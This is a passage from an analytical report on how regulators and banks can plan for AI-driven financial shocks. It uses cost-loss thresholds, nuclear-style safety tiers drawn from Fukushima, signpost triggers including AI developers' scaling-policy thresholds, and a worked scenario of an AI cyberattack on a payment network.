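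| AI-driven cyber disruption | Bank of England | Ranges from little further gain to rapid gain | No figure | Results of model tests | Planned for 2027 |
| Cloud provider disruption | Bank of England | None | Not published | Shared suppliers | Test under way, AI absent |
| Destructive cyberattack | ECB | None | Core databases damaged | Prevention assumed to fail | Tested in 2024, AI absent |
| AI adoption disappoints | ECB | Adopted more slowly than hoped | No figure | Ambitious earnings forecasts | Discussed |
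| Fault at a shared AI provider | ECB | Present systems | No figure | Few providers | Discussed |
| AI threats to financial stability | Federal Reserve | Not specified | No figure | Barr's speeches | Discussed, absent from main bank test |
| Five futures for 2030 | UK Government Office for Science | From disappointing to highly advanced | No figure | Combinations of five uncertainties | Discussed |
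| Four paths to 2030 | OECD | From a stall to acceleration | No figure | Trends, bottlenecks, experts | Discussed |

Both AI scenarios with economic figures assume that AI disappoints. This probably reflects the available data, which include many market crashes but no sudden replacement of office staff, rather than a belief that AI is more likely to fail than succeed.

### Foresight or reaction

The Bank of England foresaw the kind of shock that Mythos represented but not its size or timing. Before the model appeared, the Bank had named AI-driven cyberattacks as a risk in April 2025, helped the industry produce scenarios by that autumn, and promised to add AI to its own cyber tests. Yet the operational test it launched in April 2026 did not mention AI, and it confirmed a frontier AI scenario only after Mythos had changed officials' view of what attackers might do. The Financial Stability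 Board's change of emphasis between October 2025 and August 2026 looks more like a reaction than foresight.

The Bank seems to have drawn a general lesson from the surprise. In its July report, it warned of further "step change" moments in other fields and said that quantum computing, which could eventually break widely used encryption, might also advance faster than expected. It told firms to start planning their move to new encryption immediately. Because quantum computing has not yet caused an emergency, this warning is better evidence of foresight than adding the last surprise to the list of shocks.

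Leaving AI out of the 2026 test was defensible. Supervisors can run only a few large exercises, which occupy the same security staff who install fixes. A scenario written in early 2025 would probably have assumed the slower pace of AI progress that researchers were then measuring, so banks might have prepared for too weak an attacker. The cloud scenario was also sensible, since a cloud failure can happen with or without AI. As late as July, Bailey wrote that people seemed to have used the new models mainly for good purposes, such as finding and repairing flaws. Nobody has shown that omitting AI from the test caused any harm.

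Whether to wait for better information before running a test depends on how long that information will stay useful. Suppose a test run now would reduce expected losses by £10 million a year, while a better-informed test run a year later would reduce them by £15 million a year. After three years, each would have saved £30 million, so waiting saves more only if the later test stays useful for more than two years. A test of how banks rebuild damaged databases may stay useful that long, but a test that depends on what the best AI model can do is unlikely to.

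The calculation also assumes that the Bank can run only one test. If it can run a small exercise now and a better one later, it gives up much less by starting early. The Bank could have run such an exercise by asking every large bank to work through one of the two industry scenarios from 2025.

Waiting is easiest to defend for herding, because regulators can watch firms hand over trading decisions to AI and still have time to respond. It is much harder to defend for cyberattacks. Banks may need years to replace old systems they cannot patch quickly, whereas Powell called his crisis meeting with Wall Street executives within days of the Mythos announcement.

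## Combining the methods into tiers, margins and triggers for revision

Whether a bank should replace old systems before criminals attack them with AI depends on what the work would cost and save, as well as on how likely the attack is. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to a 1922 paper by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. If preparing costs C and would avoid a loss of L, it pays on average when

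probability of the event > C ÷ L.

A scenario designer can use this cost-loss rule to set the plausibility boundary. A committee then only has to decide whether a shock's probability is above or below a particular number, which is easier than agreeing on whether it feels plausible.

### Working through the rule

Suppose a defence against an attack on payments costs £20 million a year and would prevent a loss of £2 billion. The threshold is 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1 percent a year. If forecasters give the attack a 0.5 percent annual chance, the defence saves £10 million a year on average, which is less than it costs, so the committee leaves the attack out.

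Now suppose that such events have happened three times as often as forecasters expected. The corrected probability is 1.5 percent, the average saving is £30 million, and the attack is inside the boundary. For larger probabilities, planners should multiply the odds rather than the probability, since tripling a 40 percent chance would give 120 percent. Tripling the odds raises 40 percent to 67 percent.

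The correction is only as reliable as the forecasting record behind it. If forecasters gave 0.5 percent to each of 400 independent events and six happened rather than the expected two, the best estimate of the true rate is 1.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.3 percent. The record for AI is far thinner. Most of the resolved forecasts concern test scores, and in the laboratory trial with novices, forecasters overestimated what people would do with AI. A factor of three for an AI-driven disaster is therefore a judgement, and planners should apply it only to the links where forecasts have been too low.

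The boundary also depends on who is planning. If the payment network's operator would bear only £100 million of the £2 billion loss, its threshold is 20 percent, while a central bank that counts everyone's losses should use 1 percent. They can agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to prepare, which is a good reason for regulators to set the requirement.

The probability needed to justify a defence also depends on how much damage it would prevent, because L is only the loss that preparation would avoid. If a defence prevents only half the damage, the event must be twice as likely to justify the same spending. If nothing the planner could do would help, preparation isn't justified at any probability. If one defence works against several events, the planner should compare its cost with the total expected savings across all of them.

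### Where the rule breaks down

The rule requires a probability, but there may be no good estimate for a new AI shock. If two equally credible experts say 0.1 percent and 5 percent, the average is about 2.5 percent and the committee should prepare. But this result comes almost entirely from the second expert. On a panel of ten, one member who gives each shock a 20 percent chance will bring every shock inside a 1 percent boundary. The committee should therefore look at the reasons for the highest estimates before taking the average.

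The rule also treats a loss of £2 billion as twice as bad as a loss of £1 billion. That is wrong for a bank with £1.5 billion of capital, which would survive the smaller loss but not the larger one. A 0.5 percent annual chance of ruin compounds to 9.5 percent over 20 years, and the bank may sensibly pay more to avoid that risk than it would save on average.

*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows how much a decision can depend on whether the goal is to minimize average losses or limit extreme ones. In its example, a damaging event happens on one day in 30, and protecting against it costs a tenth of the loss. To minimize average losses, users should accept false alarms on about 8 percent of the days without an event, which lets them catch just under half of the events. To limit extreme losses, they should accept false alarms on about 23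 percent of those days, which lets them catch about three-quarters of the events. The difference grows as events become rarer.

The best threshold can be higher than C ÷ L, though, if users stop responding after too many false alarms (Roulston and Smith, 2004). A board that has paid for several AI scenarios without seeing any of them happen may ignore the next one, so a planner who fears ruin has to weigh a lower threshold against the risk of losing the board's attention.

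### Tiers and the Fukushima tsunami

With a single boundary, planners can only prepare fully or not at all, but they usually have cheaper options. Suppose that for £1 million the payment operator could set up a manual backup that avoids £500 million of the £2 billion loss. The backup is worth setting up at any probability above 0.2 percent. Choosing the full defence instead costs another £19 million and avoids another £1.5 billion, so it is worth doing above about 1.3 percent. The cheaper option therefore raises the probability needed to justify the full defence, and the single boundary becomes two, with a tier between them where only the backup is worthwhile.

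Nuclear engineers have worked with tiers for decades. The design basis is the set of events that a plant must withstand. IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, a 2024 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out different requirements for worse events:

| Tier | What a nuclear plant must achieve | A version for a payment network |
|---|---|---|
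| Design basis | Little or no harm from radiation, and no need for protective measures outside the plant | Payments continue |
| Design extension | Protective measures limited in time and area are enough, and there is time to take them | Payments stop but resume within a day |
| Practical elimination | No early or large release of radioactive material | Nobody permanently loses their account records |

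Designers can treat an event as practically eliminated only if they show that it is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. Nobody could show this about a jump in AI capability, but planners may be able to show it about some kinds of damage. For example, if a bank keeps a tested copy of its records on equipment with no connection to any network, an AI that breaks into the network still cannot delete that copy.

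The nuclear industry strengthened the second and third tiers after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The plant's designers had assumed a maximum flood level of 3.1 metres, the height of a tsunami that reached a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. TEPCO, the plant's operator, says it later prepared for 5.4 to 6.1 metres, using a method that Japanese engineers published in 2002. That method assumed no earthquake large enough to cause a tsunami would occur along the part of the ocean trench nearest the plant. Also in 2002, a government research body warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along that trench.

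Between 2007 and 2009, TEPCO made a trial calculation based on this warning, which gave a tsunami height of around 15 metres. The company and its regulator decided the result needed more study. According to the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident, TEPCO took no interim measures against a wave of that height and the regulator did not ask for any. The engineers' review was still under way on March 11, 2011, when a tsunami of about 15 metres flooded the plant. The water disabled the emergency power and cooling systems together, and three reactors melted down.

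TEPCO had reason to doubt the estimate, which came from a trial calculation that contradicted the accepted method. Japanese scientists also did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake was credible there. These doubts were a reasonable argument against immediately building an enormous sea wall, but waterproofing the emergency generator rooms or putting a spare generator on higher ground would have been worth doing at a much lower probability than the wall. TEPCO put off both the wall and the smaller measures until it knew whether the estimate was right.

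The earthquake also exceeded the plant's design assumptions, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety equipment, because the designers had left generous margins. They had left no comparable margin for flooding. Flooding also has what engineers call a cliff edge, a point where a slightly worse event causes much worse damage. A wave just below the generators does little harm, but a slightly higher one can disable them all. The payment network also has a cliff edge if it works with 29 banks offline but fails with 30.

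Regulators changed their requirements after the accident. The IAEA's design standards of 2012, revised in 2016, require designers to consider events beyond the design basis, practically eliminate early or large releases, and make it possible to connect mobile power and cooling equipment. Designers must also leave enough margin to avoid cliff edges. Before the accident, Japan had no rule requiring companies to reassess the dangers to existing plants. It now applies new safety standards to old plants too.

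### Triggers that reopen the plan

TEPCO's calculation had little effect because nobody had agreed in advance what to do if the estimate rose. Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues described in a 1993 RAND report, addresses this problem. Planners list the assumptions that would ruin the plan if they failed. For each one, they name signposts, which are events or measurements that would show it starting to fail. They also choose some actions to help the assumption hold and others to limit the damage if it fails.

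Adaptive pathways add timing, because planners decide in advance which measure will follow when the current one is no longer adequate. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed the method for water management in 2013. The Thames flood defence plan works similarly. Its first ten-year review brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050.

A signpost is useful only if it leaves enough time to act:

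trigger level = dangerous level − pace of change × time needed to prepare.

Suppose that an AI would threaten the payment network at 190 points on the Epoch index and that the defence takes nine months to build. If progress is 14 points a year, the trigger should be 179.5 points. If progress has doubled to 28 points a year, the trigger should be 169, a level that GPT-6 Astra has already reached. The trigger therefore depends as much on the planner's estimate of the pace of progress as on the estimate of the danger.

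Planners can also calculate how informative a signpost has to be. Following Stephenson's formula, acting on a warning reduces average losses only if

(chance of the warning when the event is coming) ÷ (chance of it otherwise) > [r ÷ (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) ÷ s],

where r is C ÷ L and s is the probability of the event before the warning. With a 1 percent threshold and a 0.5 percent forecast, the right-hand side is 2.01. If a committee expects to see criminals trading an AI hacking tool in 80 percent of the years before an attack and 30 percent of other years, the ratio is 2.7, and the signpost should change the decision. Alarming interviews with AI executives appear every year, so their ratio is close to 1 and they should change nothing.

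AI developers also use triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds, such as significantly helping people trying to make biological weapons, and the safeguards the company plans for each. Its threshold for automated research has two versions. In the first, the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

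On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's filing. The first, from October 26, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had already occurred. Anthropic also described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators", because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research that caused it.

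This is a strong argument for letting expectations trigger a response, especially when preparation is slow. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it kept some of its forecasts out of METR's published assessment. A company could therefore declare early that it had reached a threshold, for publicity, or put off the declaration for years.

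Observed triggers are easier to check, but they are less objective than they look. In August, Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, which may also make observed triggers less reliable.

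Events make the clearest triggers because everyone can agree on whether they have happened, for example whether a developer has released a model's weights or thieves have stolen them. But attackers may already have the model by then, so events work best as triggers for measures that take days rather than months. A fixed review date needs no evidence, so it is a good backup in case the list of signposts left something out.

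A developer can also rewrite its own triggers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. This may be sensible for the company, but if a bank's plan refers to "Anthropic's threshold", the bank's trigger could change too. The bank should copy the threshold's definition into its own plan.

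The bank should also write down what happens when the trigger is met. Anthropic's policy calls for comprehensive logs of its AI development and ambitious security research at this threshold, but does not require the company to stop training models. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still evaluating the implications. Reopening a plan takes little more than a meeting, so the bank can reasonably do that based on an expectation it cannot verify, but it should want better evidence before spending £20 million.

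### One scenario from start to finish

Suppose a central bank and the payment network's operator meet in early December 2026 to consider an AI attack that takes 30 of 100 banks offline at once. The AI scores and trends below are real, but the costs and probabilities are invented. As in the earlier example, a manual backup costs £1 million and the full defence costs £20 million, each for one year of protection.

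**Planning horizon.** The full defence takes a year to build, so it would start protecting the network in December 2027. The committee therefore needs to know what attackers will be able to do by then, and how likely an attack is during 2028. The manual backup takes only a few weeks, so it can also protect the network in the meantime.

The best public model scores 174 on the Epoch index. At the two-year trend of 14 points a year, the best score would be 188 in December 2027. In the 13 months to November 2026, the frontier advanced about seven months further than that trend would have taken it. The committee's starting point is a jump of the same size, seven months.

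**Margin for forecast error.** Experts' ranges for AI progress have been too narrow, so the committee extends the jump to 12 months. The best score would then be 202, which requires progress at twice the old trend. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is also a doubling, but its figure across all developers is lower. A 12-month jump is therefore severe for the industry as a whole, though some evidence supports it.

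The committee assumes that open-weight models will lag the best closed ones by six months, the middle of the Bank of England's range. The best model that criminals could download in December 2027 would then score 188 at the doubled pace and 181 at the old pace, both above today's best score of 174. If the lag holds, the committee's baseline should include attackers with a model better than any now on sale. The jump affects only how much better that model is.

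**Damage.** An index score doesn't show whether a model could disable a bank whose security team fights back, so the committee has to judge each link:

- a 20 percent chance that the frontier gets at least 12 months ahead of the trend
- if so, a 70 percent chance that criminals obtain a model about six months behind it
- if they do, a 20 percent chance that a group attempts the attack during 2028
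- if it tries, a 20 percent chance that 30 banks go offline at once.

The chance of the whole sequence is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.56 percent.

**Tier.** On its own, this scenario's 0.56 percent chance justifies the backup, which is worth building above 0.2 percent, but not the full defence, which is worth building above about 1.3 percent. Both would also help against other attacks. The committee puts the chance of the same damage at 0.4 percent from criminals using less advanced AI, and at another 0.4 percent from attackers who do not rely on AI. If these events are separate, the total is 1.36 percent, which is just enough to justify the full defence.

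The decision is close. If the chance that a group attempts the attack after a jump is 10 percent instead of 20, the total falls to 1.08 percent and the committee should settle for the backup. The committee also has less evidence about criminals' intentions than about any other link. It should set up the backup immediately, since almost any version of the numbers supports that. Before signing the larger contract, it should ask its threat-intelligence company about criminals' intentions.

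**Review date.** The committee will meet again on March 1, 2027. By then the best score should be about 177 on the old trend and 181 in the scenario. It will meet within ten days if any of these happens first:

- a public model scores above 181
- an open-weight model reaches 174, which before March would mean a lag of less than four months
- a model beats a realistic network with a security team defending it
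- thieves steal the weights of a leading model.

The plan should also include conditions for scaling back, because otherwise each review can only add to the cost. If the best score is still 174 in June, or banks show in live tests that they can restore payments within hours, the committee should consider cancelling the full defence.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Best score and two-year trend | 174, and 14 points a year | Measured |
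| Last year's gain on the trend | 7 months | Measured |
| Margin for forecast error | 5 months | Judged, with METR's estimate as a guide |
| Lag of open-weight models | 6 months | Estimated from past models, judged for 2027 |
| Chance of each link and of other attacks | 0.56%, 0.4% and 0.4% in total | Judged |
| Cost and building time of the defences | £1 million and £20 million, weeks and a year | Measurable from suppliers' quotes |
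| Loss avoided | £500 million and £2 billion | Judged, with past outages as a guide |

Almost everything the committee can measure concerns AI models or its own suppliers. The committee relies on judgement for what happens after criminals get the model, and a more precise index score would not help with that.

### When margins pile up

A critic could object that a cautious committee will add a margin at every step and produce an absurd scenario. Suppose its members raise the four probabilities to 40, 90, 40 and 40 percent, each of which seems defensible by itself. The chance of the whole sequence rises about tenfold, from 0.56 to 5.8 percent, even though none of the members believes the result.

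The objection is correct. Suppose a calculation multiplies five uncertain inputs, each with a one-in-ten chance of being more than double its best estimate. A designer who doubles all five gets a result 32 times the best estimate. If the errors are independent and follow the same bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true result has only about a 1 in 480 chance of being that high. To keep the chance at one in ten, the designer should multiply the best estimate by 2 to the power of √5, or about 4.7.

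But if the errors always occur together, 32 is the right factor. Real inputs lie in between. Faster progress at the frontier probably also speeds up open-weight models, so errors about the gain and about access tend to occur together, but criminals' motives may have little to do with either. A committee can allow for this by estimating each link in turn, assuming the earlier ones have happened, as in the worked scenario.

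The simplest remedy is to use best estimates everywhere and add one visible margin. In the scenario, the committee added the margin to the size of the jump, where the evidence of forecast error is strongest. The committee's 20 percent estimate for a jump of that size already allows for experts giving ranges that are too narrow, so the committee should not also triple the final probability. Nuclear engineers similarly distinguish between cautious assumptions, which they use for events a plant must withstand, and best estimates, which the IAEA lets them use to show that a plant could contain the damage from a worse accident.

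A single margin can still miss a point just beyond it where losses jump. The committee should therefore rerun the scenario with slightly worse values, such as 35 banks offline instead of 30 or a recovery time of six days instead of five. If losses rise only a little, the exact position of the boundary matters less than the committee may have feared. If they rise from £2 billion to £10 billion, the committee should find out what fails and fix that first.
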